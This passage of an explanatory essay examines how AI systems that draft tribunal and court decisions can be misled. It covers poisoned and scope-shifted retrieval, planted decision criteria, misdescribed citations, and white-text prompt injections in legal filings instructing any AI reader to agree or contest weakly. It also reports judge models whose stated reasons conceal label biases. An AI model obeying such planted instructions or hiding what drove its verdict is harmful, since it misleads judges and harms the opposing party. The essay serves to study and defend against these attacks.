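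While answering, the models may never have judged whether the rule applied, because a question about which licence covers Android doesn't ask for that judgment. Whether or not they did, the stated limit had too little influence on the answer. The scope was already visible in 95.4% of the contexts. When the researchers rewrote the documents to state it more clearly, without changing the facts, the target-error rate fell from 70.8% to 22.6%. General reminders about scope, requests for clarification and a second look at the answer lowered the rate only to between 48.6% and 61.9%.

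A medical study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), found a similar gap in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity as the model read cases written by physicians. The classifier separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, where 50% is chance, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The study subtracts one figure from the other to measure the gap, which suggests too much precision because the figures measure different things. The classifier also had training for this task that the model did not have. Fan and colleagues' evidence is more direct in this respect, because the model itself gave both the wrong answer and the correct judgment about the rule.

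An AI system could therefore pass a tribunal's quiz on the scope of each rule and still draft bad decisions. The tribunal would have to test the system's draft decisions, with closely related rules among the retrieved texts.

### Checking applicability before answering

Fan and colleagues turned the direct question into a defence. In a first call, the model works out what the question requires, lists the rules in the retrieved texts with their stated scopes, and judges whether each one applies, citing the evidence for each judgement. A second call writes the answer, with an instruction to use only the rules judged applicable. The documents stay in the database for other questions.

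They compared this with other checks that had the same information and similar resources. The last column shows accuracy on questions the rule does govern.

| Check | Attacker's answer | Correct answers within the rule's scope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 85.1% |
| Screening each passage | 67.6% | 82.9% |
| Fact-checking | 65.1% | 81.6% |
| General re-check | 61.9% | 83.3% |
| Judging the documents as a set | 40.1% | 76.1% |
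| Checking alignment with the task | 31.2% | 79.5% |
| Checking each rule's applicability | 16.4% | 82.1% |

Fact-checking barely helped, unsurprisingly, since the facts were true. The applicability check lowered accuracy by three percentage points on questions within the rule's scope, and from 72.4% to 70.8% on clean material. It also needed a second model call and raised the average amount of text processed from about 2,900 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). For a tribunal deciding whether someone gets €900 back, the extra computing probably matters little, but the three-point loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss.

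Most of the benefit depended on making the answer follow the system's judgment of whether a rule applied. When the system made that judgment but didn't restrict the answer accordingly, the target-error rate was still 52.7%. A design that prints a scope warning beside an unchanged draft may have the same weakness.

The paper also gives a formal guarantee that no inapplicable rule can contribute to an accepted answer. It makes several assumptions:

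- The system records every use of a rule that matters to the answer, with the correct rule and scope.
- The check never marks an inapplicable use as applicable.
- Only uses marked applicable can enter the reasoning, and the answer relies on nothing else.

If the check can't decide, the system leaves the rule out. For legitimate uses to survive, the check must also approve every one of them. The guarantee follows almost immediately from these assumptions, since a perfect check that the system always obeys will let no out-of-scope rule through. In practice, the guarantee is useful for identifying what can go wrong. The tested version enforces the check's judgments only through an instruction in the prompt, which a model can fail to follow.

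Fan and colleagues measured these failures by letting the attacker target each stage of the check. With the same budget, the best combination of tactics doubled the target-error rate under the defence, from 12.1% to 24.1%. The remaining errors were spread fairly evenly across misreading the question, extracting the wrong rule or scope, misjudging applicability and ignoring the verdict. In another test, the researchers replaced the automatic extraction and judgments with audited ones, which cut the rate from 16.4% to 5.4%. Better reading of rules and questions would remove most of the errors, but some would persist even with correct verdicts.

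The applicability check also depends on the rule's stated scope being correct. Noor and Jiang (2026) found in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* that rules a system learns from genuine incidents can become too broad and block legitimate requests. An applicability check would still approve applying such a rule to those requests, because they fall within its stated scope.

The check also does not replace defences against false texts. It reduced LENS's success rate over all 4,000 attempts to 11.9%, compared with 21.8% to 37.4% under five published defences that filter or compare documents. But PoisonedRAG's success rate was still 28.9% under the check, and four of those five defences reduced it further.

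### Planted tests for deciding a case

An attacker can also supply the criteria a system uses to decide. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) studied this with three tasks, which were identifying spam emails, toxic comments and negative film reviews. Their attack adds criteria to the text under review without changing the system's task or telling the model which label to choose. For example, if a spam email contains no links, the attacker might add a rule that spam must contain links.

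The attacker's model reads labelled examples, lists reasons for each label, and groups similar reasons. It then picks reasons that often go with the correct label but don't hold for the target text. It presents them as binding rules, works through them step by step, and concludes that the correct label doesn't fit. The attack treats a common sign as a necessary condition. For example, many spam emails contain links, but an email can be spam without one.

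Attacks written by Qwen3-30B reversed 78% to 93% of the correct decisions by Qwen3-4B and 94% to 96% of those by Gemma-3-27B. The criteria alone, without the worked reasoning, reversed 35% to 62%. Criteria drawn from 1,000 invented emails worked just as well on real ones, so the attacker didn't need real examples. Results varied more across all five models tested, which also included Mistral-3.2-24B and GPT-OSS-20B, and some models resisted well on one task but not on another.

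Defences that train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads only partly stopped the attack, which still succeeded 47% to 59% of the time under StruQ and 15% to 55% under SecAlign. These defences guard against attempts to change the model's task, but in this attack the model keeps doing its task and applies the wrong test. In a separate experiment, Gemma-3-27B gave the attacker's label while still following most of the operator's additional instructions, such as a required output format. A monitor that tracked how much attention the model paid to its original instructions could still distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones.

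The experiments used simple labels rather than legal decisions. In court, lawyers are supposed to propose tests and argue that their opponents fail them, so a tribunal can't treat every criterion in a filing as an attack. But it can require the system to find an authority for the criterion and check that it applies. When Fan and colleagues adapted the criteria attack to retrieved documents, it produced the attacker's answer 41.8% of the time, and their applicability check reduced this to 13.7%.

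A planted remark can shift a decision even when it is true. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the evidence, questioning whether part of that evidence was enough to support the correct conclusion. In one software review, they added the accurate remark that the program wrote data within the limits of its memory. The model then labeled the code safe, although it had an unrelated flaw. This resembles a scope error because a point about one part of the program decided the verdict on all of it.

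The attacker could try up to ten sentences on each case, and overturned an average of 57.8% of correct medical answers by eight OpenAI models and 66.8% of those by ten open-weight models. GPT-5.6-terra, the most accurate on the medical questions, changed 47.6% of its correct answers under this attack and 26.8% when the attacker had to choose one sentence without testing any. On the software questions, the attacker overturned 93.1% of the open-weight models' correct answers. Those models were right only 54.4% of the time on a set split evenly between safe and vulnerable code, so many of their correct answers were probably close to guesses, which are easy to overturn.

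### True statements that mislead together

Scope errors belong to a wider group of attacks that combine true documents to produce a false conclusion. Fan and colleagues cite Gondhalekar and Patel's *COMA* (2026) as a study of such combinations. In *TopoGuard*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) give the example of a text about Boeing's facilities in Seattle and another about drug trafficking in the city, which together may lead a model to link Boeing to the trafficking. In a small test, such combinations misled Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 17 of 50 cases.

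Three AI-based content filters scored 50% to 58% at recognising these combinations, where 50% is chance, even when given all the texts together. Two of them look for harmful content, so their failure isn't surprising. Dahal and Xiong's detector measures how closely the retrieved passages are related and flags sets that fall into separate clusters. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, one version caught 32.6% of the attacks in HotpotQA but only 5.6% in MuSiQue, where ordinary questions also connect distant subjects. The detector would probably miss a scope error in the deposit dispute, because the general rule and its exception are both about tenants, walls and paint.

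People and models also fill gaps between facts that do belong together. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments about six news events to suggest 1,090 rumours. They used a method from an earlier paper, *Lying with Truths* (2026). One set of posts placed a police officer at the start of the 2015 *Charlie Hebdo* attack and later reported his death. The model concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts didn't establish. Twelve of the 14 models tested, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families, accepted the suggested claims more than 65% of the time.

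Accepting some of these claims was less clearly a mistake. One claim was that the gunman in Ottawa was a convert to Islam, and the posts themselves mentioned a conversion. Still, the order and selection of the fragments mattered a great deal. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full method succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% when a single prompt wrote the posts. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five copies of a model took a majority vote or when another model reviewed their reports. The copies had all read the same posts, so their agreement added no new evidence.

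A system can make the same kind of inference from a court file. If one document records that a tenant held a party and another records marks on the wall a week later, the system's draft may state that the party caused the marks. Checking each document would confirm both facts, and no rule would be applied outside its scope. To catch the unsupported claim, the system would have to recognize that it had inferred the cause itself and look for evidence of it.

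Selection can mislead even without a false inference of this kind. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) points out that documents can be correct and on topic but collectively favour one side, and that filters looking for unusual texts may miss this. Someone who decides which past cases a tribunal stores could include only genuine cases that tenants lost. Many might apply, but the system could not retrieve the cases that tenants won.

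## Citations that misstate what they cite

A tribunal that stores only genuine, fairly chosen decisions can still get a bad draft if a brief or the model itself misstates one of them. In the deposit dispute, the landlord might cite the real ruling on scuffed paint as authority that tenants must pay for repainting, even though the tenant won that case. The name, date and court would all be correct, so a person checking the citation would have to read the decision to find the error.

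### Five ways for a citation to be false

Someone who cites a case asserts that it exists, that its name and reference match, that the judge wrote the quoted words, that the case supports the point, and that it is still law. Any of these claims can be false, and they need different checks.

| What is false | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The case | *Varghese*, which ChatGPT invented in *Mata v. Avianca* | Existence |
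| The name on a real reference | "Holliday", whose reference leads to *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* | Existence, if the checker compares names |
| The quotation | Words in quotation marks that appear nowhere in the opinion | Text match |
| The holding | The scuffed-paint ruling, cited for the landlord | Reading for support |
| The claim that it is still law | The "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, after 2022 | Current status |

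Software can check whether a reference exists. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that matches the references in a brief against more than 18 million in a public archive and flags those it can't find. The software also has to compare names to catch an invented name on a real reference, while allowing for abbreviations and typing mistakes.

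Anyone with the full text of an opinion can also check a quotation mechanically. But a match proves only that the words appear in the opinion. They may come from a dissent, or from a passage describing one party's argument, as in the Second Life case that Westlaw's tool misstated.

The only way Hicks can recommend to catch a false holding is to read the cited case carefully. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* explains that quicker methods fail because the case will pass a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's service for tracking how later courts have treated a decision, and a skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law.

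An overruled case passes every check except the last. Reading the opinion carefully doesn't help, because it was written before a higher court overruled it. A lawyer with a paid subscription can usually look up the case's status in seconds, so for lawyers the false holding is probably the hardest of the five to catch. For a tenant without a lawyer or a subscription, the overruled case may well be the hardest.

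### A correction that left the false law in place

A lawyer in Delaware tried to correct one kind of false citation and produced another, according to *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), an order of the state's Court of Chancery. The dispute concerned the advance payment of legal fees. The plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, 2026, and five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law.

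The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, acknowledged that a generative AI tool had revised the text and that he had not verified the citations. He blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief, which kept the false statements but removed the quotation marks around them.

One of them concerned a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* The corrected brief still cited it to show that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries, people with a duty to act in a company's interest, nearly always have a financial stake aligned with the company's. Will found no such idea in *Perconti*, which is about someone using corporate funds for personal benefit.

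Without the quotation marks, the brief looked more careful but was harder to check. A word search of the opinion would have exposed the error before, but now someone had to read the opinion to find it. When the defendants objected again, Rollo replied that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, and he accused the defendants of using the errors to gain an advantage.

The plaintiffs won the fee dispute in February, but Will kept the question of the citations open. In July she ordered Rollo and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain themselves, including why the quotation marks had gone and the flawed propositions had stayed. Both apologised and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*.

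*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in November Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She spared the firm, which had a written policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm was testing, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed without rechecking them.

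The original errors look accidental. The failed correction is harder to classify, because by then Rollo knew that the text was unreliable. Brinsa compares it with a clearer case of deceit, in which a federal government lawyer filed invented quotations and misstated holdings. The lawyer told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but didn't mention that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

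Courts don't agree on how seriously to take such errors when the cases are real. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a creditor's lawyer had used false quotations and misattributed authority. The majority reminded the lawyer to be careful. Judge Hamilton dissented, writing that the errors had made the court's work harder and deserved the sort of sanction the court had imposed for hallucinated citations.

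### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. The list had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

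The quarterly figures for 2026 fall from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the final quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He also thinks the total is relatively small.

Some of the fall may be due to delays in finding cases. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, counted 2,184 cases on the list on October 10, so it grew by 150 in about six weeks. Robert gives only 117 cases for the whole quarter to date, so some of the additions seem to be older decisions that had only just come to light. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise as more are found.

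Charlotin labels each entry by the kind of falsehood. "Fabricated" covers invented cases, statutes and exhibits, and separate labels cover false quotations, misrepresented material and outdated law. An entry can have several labels. The table below shows the labels in 50 consecutive entries, for decisions dated November 4 to 17, 2025. The last column also includes one judge and one expert witness.

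| Label | Lawyers (19) | Self-represented people (29) | All entries (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 16 | 22 | 39 |
| False quotations | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Misrepresented | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Outdated law | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Eleven of the 50 entries have no label for fabrication, so all eleven might have passed a check that every cited source exists. Misrepresentation appears in 12 of the 19 entries for lawyers and in 9 of the 29 for self-represented people. Lawyers may be more likely to confirm that a case exists and check nothing further, or judges may read lawyers' filings more closely, but two weeks of decisions are too few to tell.

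An AI system can misstate cases even when it starts from real ones. In one of these entries, a lawyer in Kentucky did his own research, gave ChatGPT the resulting list and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. The entry records three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones. In another, a plaintiff in Indiana got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further hallucinations.

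The British trend looks different. Lee (2026) counted 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* on October 28, up from 76 eight weeks earlier in his *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*. Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three cases when he began writing about them in February 2025, and expected better technology to end the problem. He provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the other 18% mixed or unclear. He gives no comparable breakdown by type of falsehood.

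Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports a third, much lower count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. The Bureau searched published judgments for one year and included problems unrelated to precedent, such as AI-written witness statements. Lee covers the whole United Kingdom over a longer period, counts suspected and disputed incidents, and warns that his entries are not necessarily separate judgments.

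### What a count of court decisions leaves out

A false citation enters these lists only after somebody notices it and a court writes about it, so the kinds that are easy to notice are more likely to be listed. Fabrication outnumbers misrepresentation by 39 to 21 in the sample above, but this may reflect how people check citations as much as what models get wrong.

People with every reason to notice false citations can still miss most of them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in a motion where the lawyers had misquoted an authority, cited one that didn't support the point, or relied on one from the wrong jurisdiction. The judge began drafting an order, then waited to see how the opposing lawyers would respond. They flagged only one of the eight, a false quotation. If the judge had relied on them to find the errors, the other seven might have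 gone unnoticed.

A lawyer can also miss defective citations in a colleague's draft. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) considered filings with defective AI-generated citations. One of the lawyers had received his colleagues' drafts on the day they were due. He read them in full and followed the arguments, but he didn't check the quotations or citations because none caught his attention.

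A falling count could therefore mean that filings are improving, that errors are becoming harder to see, or both. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit gave some support to the second explanation in February 2026, when it observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

The lists are also weak evidence about who used AI. Charlotin includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, on his own judgement. In 38 of the 50 sampled entries, the column for the AI tool reads only "Implied". Lee writes that inclusion in his tracker does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly. People invented and misread cases long before language models did. (Small clerical errors occur too. An analysis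 at Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, took 117 entries about American lawyers and had to drop three, two because the party had no lawyer and one because it was a duplicate.)

The lists also don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain citations that courts never questioned. Better data exist for scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 were hallucinated. Journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of American courts would be difficult because most cases are in state courts and, as Hicks notes, only the federal courts collect their filings in one place. It would also find only references that don't exist, so it would miss *Perconti*.

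### Testing the legal research tools

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose the questions and examine every answer, whether or not anyone complains. Magesh and colleagues ran one on the commercial tools whose mistakes about issuer, rank, scope and status were described earlier. They preregistered the study, committing to its design before collecting the results. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, put them to three commercial tools and GPT-4, and reviewed the answers by hand.

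Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement. An answer that states the law correctly but cites a case that doesn't support it therefore counts as hallucinated. This standard is stricter than a test of truth alone, which is appropriate for a normative system. They count refusals and true statements without citations as incomplete.

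A citation and the claim it supports can both be wrong. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that supposedly made certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court could not excuse a missed one. The paragraph doesn't exist, and a 2004 Supreme Court decision makes the claim itself unlikely to be true.

The headline range of hallucination rates, 17% to 33%, doesn't show how much the tools differed. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers more than 60% of the time, which helped keep its hallucination rate down. If at least 17% of its answers were hallucinations and fewer than 40% were complete, then more than two-fifths of its complete answers were wrong or wrongly sourced. For Lexis+ AI, the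 figure is about one-fifth.

Vendors had promised more than this. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval cut the Westlaw tool's hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis spoke of answers grounded in a "closed universe of authoritative content". Magesh and colleagues complain that marketing material often leaves "hallucination" undefined, so a company could truthfully guarantee that every linked case exists and still sell a tool that misdescribes those cases.

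There are fair objections to using the study's figures today. The researchers designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so the rates don't measure how often the tools fail in a lawyer's ordinary work. The products tested also date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

Invented references have become much rarer. Two Stanford researchers retested 50 widely cited quirks of language models on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never made up references, but their tendency to agree with the user had grown stronger, according to a Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (roughly, "AI models no longer invent references, but they flatter more and more"). A lawyer who asks for a case supporting a particular point may now get a real case that the model describes as more helpful than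 it is.

Recent legal evidence is consistent with this but more limited. Hicks summarises a 2026 test in which Harvey, the legal AI startup, used real court records to evaluate AI-written briefs. Although the cases they cited were real, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

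Professional tools also still cause trouble in court. Law360's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026) reports that a lawyer was sanctioned $4,000 in January 2026 for eight bad citations, which the judge traced to one of the most prominent legal research tools. This appears to be the Pennsylvania matter described above. None of this gives an error rate for the current versions of Lexis+ AI or Westlaw's tool. It suggests that checking whether a cited source exists catches a shrinking share of the mistakes, and that checking whether the source supports the claim and is still good law matters more than it did in 2023.

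### Whether references persuade a model

A false citation can also affect a decision by making the argument around it look stronger. Researchers study this mostly in LLM judges, which are language models that score answers or choose the better of two. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes the problem as authority bias, in which a judge model gives an answer undue credit for invoking research, standards or experts, even if the references are irrelevant or invented. In the paper's example, a wrong answer about a telecoms standard might outscore a correct one because it cites technical documents that don't exist.

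Testing for this requires adding authority without adding information. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to add one or two invented citations and some academic jargon to wrong answers without changing the claim. It also makes the correct answers sound casual and hesitant. This creates a hard test for a judge model, but a wrong verdict could result from the fake citations, the weakened correct answer, or both.

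Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, separate the effects more cleanly. They paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, then compared the four combinations with claims that had no citation. They tested seven models with 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Adding a citation consistently raised the models' error rates, whether the citation was real or fabricated.

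Fabricated citations attached to true claims had the largest effect, raising error rates by 3 to 22 percentage points. This is surprising because a model that simply deferred to citations would be pushed towards the right answer. The models may have endorsed the invented source along with the true claim, or the dubious source may have made them less likely to accept the claim. Either would be a problem for a tribunal, but the remedies would differ.

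More reassuringly, the models were comparatively robust on legal claims, and the prestige of the journal or other venue made almost no difference. The finding on prestige seems at odds with *One Shot Dominance*, where adding an institution and a date to a false document made GPT-4o far more likely to repeat it. But the models in that experiment had to choose between contradictory documents, and an endorsement may have more influence when nothing else favors one document over the other. A dispute between two parties is more like that choice than like an assessment of a single claim.

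Labels can have a similar effect to references. *The Judge Who Never Admits* tells a judge model that an expert, an ordinary person or a language model wrote each answer, then swaps the labels and compares the verdicts:

shift = (how often the first answer wins with the labels one way round) − (how often it wins with them swapped)

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judge models consistently preferred answers labelled as coming from experts, then people in general, then language models, then unknown authors. The models also preferred answers labelled as recent. They hardly ever mentioned either label in their written reasons.

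For a tribunal, that omission may be worse than the bias, because a judge who reviews an AI draft sees the reasons but not the process that produced them. If the system favoured the landlord's argument because it had more or newer citations, the reasons in the draft would probably be about paint and leases, not the citations.

### Exploiting this from outside the database

A party needs only the right to file a brief to exploit these weaknesses. Suppose the landlord's lawyer cites twelve decisions, all real and in force, and deliberately misdescribes several. The lawyer paraphrases throughout, so there are no quotations to match, and the brief passes checks of whether each decision exists, is quoted accurately and is still in force.

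The brief is part of the case file, so the lawyer's descriptions of the decisions may reach the model in full. The decisions themselves reach it only if the retriever selects them, unless the designers have made the system fetch every authority that a party cites. With a top-k of five, the retriever returns at most five of the twelve decisions, so the model cannot check at least seven of the descriptions against the decisions themselves.

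If the scuffed-paint ruling is among the five, the model has both the ruling and the false account of it, and a good model may well detect the conflict. It is therefore safest for the lawyer to cite a decision that the retriever is unlikely to return, such as one about a garage or a hired car, and to describe it as laying down a general principle about wear. The description makes the decision sound relevant, but the decision's own text would rank low for a question about deposits.

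Nobody has tested this full sequence on a legal system. The studies of judge models use claims and short answers, and the models' comparative robustness on legal claims may carry over to briefs. But there is some evidence for each step. Lawyers sometimes miss false holdings attributed to real cases, references influence models, and the models' stated reasons seldom reveal that influence.

A lawyer caught misdescribing a case can also blame an AI tool, and a court will have difficulty proving that the lawyer did it deliberately, because so many honest lawyers have made the same mistake. Rollo's penalty was $2,500, which is more than the deposit in the imaginary dispute but very little compared with the sums in many commercial ones. The tenant has to find and read twelve decisions to discover which descriptions are false. In Pennsylvania, professional lawyers on the other side flagged one problem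 out of eight.

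## Manipulation through the case file

Because the search query comes from the case file, a party can influence which past cases the model receives by choosing which facts of the dispute to mention and how to word them. Even a party who cannot add, alter or read anything in the precedent database can do this. Choosing facts and wording is also less risky than misdescribing a precedent, because the party's statements can all be true, while someone may read the precedent and notice the misdescription.

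### Two true accounts of the same walls

Suppose that, in the deposit dispute, the paint faded over four years and the tenant's sofa rubbed grey patches into it. On moving day, the tenant's wardrobe scraped the wall by the door. The painter charged €900 to repaint everything.

The tenant's complaint mentions four years of normal use, faded paint and scuffs. The landlord's reply mentions the wardrobe, the scraped wall and the cost of repair. Neither contains a false statement, but each omits something the other side would want the tribunal to know.

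We can again use embeddings of three numbers to show the effect on retrieval. This time the first number is high for texts about deposits, the second for texts about ageing paint, and the third for texts about damage by a tenant. A query based on the tenant's account has the embedding (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and one based on the landlord's account has (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).

| Past decision | Embedding | Similarity to the tenant's account | Similarity to the landlord's account |
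|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffed paint is ordinary wear, and the tenant does not pay | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Paint has a limited life, and the tenant does not pay to renew it | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| A tenant whose furniture gouged a wall pays for the repair | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| A tenant whose dog scratched the doors pays for the repair | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.51 | 0.73 |

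With k = 2, the tenant's wording returns two decisions that tenants won, and the landlord's wording returns two that landlords won. Raising k to 4 would return all four decisions in this example. In a real database with hundreds of decisions for each side, the two extra results would probably favor the same side as the first two.

If all the embeddings have length 1, the retriever ranks past case a above past case b when

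q · (a − b) > 0

where q is the query. For the scuffed-paint and furniture decisions, a − b is (0, 0.8, −0.8). The tenant's account gives +0.27 and the landlord's gives −0.27. A party doesn't need to know these numbers. Any lawyer who has read a few favourable decisions knows what vocabulary they use, and using the same vocabulary moves the query towards them.

A query halfway between the two accounts would give both of those decisions a score of 0.82 and put them in the top two. Designers could get a similar result by searching once with each party's account and giving the model both sets of results. That works only if both parties describe the dispute. If the landlord files ten pages and the tenant half a page, a query drawn from the whole file will probably be closer to the landlord's account.

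An omitted fact can also change which precedents appear to bind. In the formal model of precedent described earlier, a genuine decision for a tenant did not bind dispute B, because the tenant in B had smoked indoors. If that tenant says nothing about smoking and the landlord never replies, the system will find no new factor in the landlord's favour and conclude that it must rule for the tenant.

### Sympathy, wording and repetition

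Language models don't always respond to framing as people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy had influenced the judges, but it made no difference to GPT-4o's decisions, which followed precedent. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to decide more like the judges, but failed.

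Posner and Saran supplied the precedent themselves, so their experiment didn't test retrieval. If a model ignores sympathy and follows whichever precedent it receives, a party has more to gain from influencing the choice of precedent.

Other experiments found models less consistent. *Not Ready for the Bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) asked models to interpret legal language and found that changing the format of the question could produce a very different conclusion. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard questions drawn from real cases. The models sometimes changed their answers when given the identical question again, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Anyone who compares two descriptions of a dispute therefore has to run each one many times to distinguish an effect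 of framing from chance. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

In the PoisonedRAG experiments, rewording the questions made the attack somewhat less successful. A party who also chooses which facts to include can presumably change the query more than rewording alone does.

### Where advocacy ends

Selecting facts is an ordinary part of advocacy. A tribunal expects the landlord to stress the wardrobe and the tenant to stress the four years, and relies on each to supply what the other leaves out. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a case about alleged privacy violations and discrimination, a judge in Connecticut had to say what goes beyond ordinary advocacy.

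Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, filed a document in late July 2026 with instructions hidden in white 3-point type, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The instructions were for any AI reader to produce text that agreed with the filing. Someone at the court noticed more white space than in Elliott's other filings and looked more closely. The Connecticut courts don't use AI to review filings, so no AI reviewer there would have read the instructions.

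Judge Walter Spader Jr. sanctioned Elliott anyway. He reasoned that a party must say anything meant to influence a decision "openly, on the record", where the other side can hear it and respond. He compared the hidden text to having an automated agent communicate secretly with a juror during a trial. He let the case continue but required Elliott to file on paper from then on.

Elliott called the filing an audit, arguing that either no AI would read the instruction and nobody would ever find it, or an AI would respond and reveal that the court was using one. This leaves out the possibility that an AI system follows the instruction, nobody notices, and the other side loses. Elliott had a stronger argument about the sanction, which was that pale grey text on a paper filing could still be there after a clerk scans it.

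404 Media uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This is mildly encouraging, but it was one attempt with an unnamed version of the model. A better test would compare many decisions with and without the hidden text, because a model's account of what influenced it may be wrong. ChatGPT also seems to have mentioned the instructions only when asked, so a busy clerk who didn't ask might not learn of them.

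Under Spader's reasoning, both accounts of the walls are legitimate, because each party can read the other's and answer it. The case is harder when a landlord's lawyer learns how the tribunal's retriever works and uses the word "damage" forty times in ordinary black type. The tenant can read every word but can't see how the repetition affected the search. Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon* raises a related worry about lawyers who write to suit a court's software, including those who don't mean to deceive anyone. A tribunal could let the parties challenge this kind of influence by showing them the query and the list of retrieved authorities. The tenant could then object that the search had missed the decisions on ordinary wear.

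### How hidden text reaches the model

A PDF records each character and its position, size and colour. If a filing contains a sentence in white text on a white page, readers can't see it. Software that extracts text for a language model often keeps the characters but discards their colour and size, so the hidden sentence looks like any other. The model then receives the operator's instructions and the filing as one sequence of text.

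CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note from the Minas Gerais judiciary's intelligence centre, explains that hidden prompts exploit models' inability to tell instructions from the text they are processing. Besides text coloured to blend into the page, it lists many hiding places, including file metadata, zero-width characters, image captions and the first letters of successive paragraphs. Selecting all the text and changing its colour would not reveal some of these.

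### The Parauapebas petition

The labour petition from Pará described at the start concerned a man who said he had worked for three years without formal registration and claimed about R$842,500. The petition contained white text with instructions for an AI system to contest it superficially and not to challenge its documents, whatever other commands the system received.

AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026) reproduces, in translation, a statement from the labour court that built Galileu, the drafting assistant described earlier. The court says that Galileu detected the hidden text, displayed a prominent alert and excluded the text from its processing, and that the judge then examined the passage himself. Lerer writes that a court clerk revealed the text by changing the font colour. Both accounts may be accurate if the clerk was following up the alert, but the difference matters to anyone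 citing the case as evidence that the tool works.

On May 12, 2026, the judge fined the worker's two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250. He held them responsible instead of their client because drafting a petition is a lawyer's job. He also upheld part of the worker's claim despite the hidden text.

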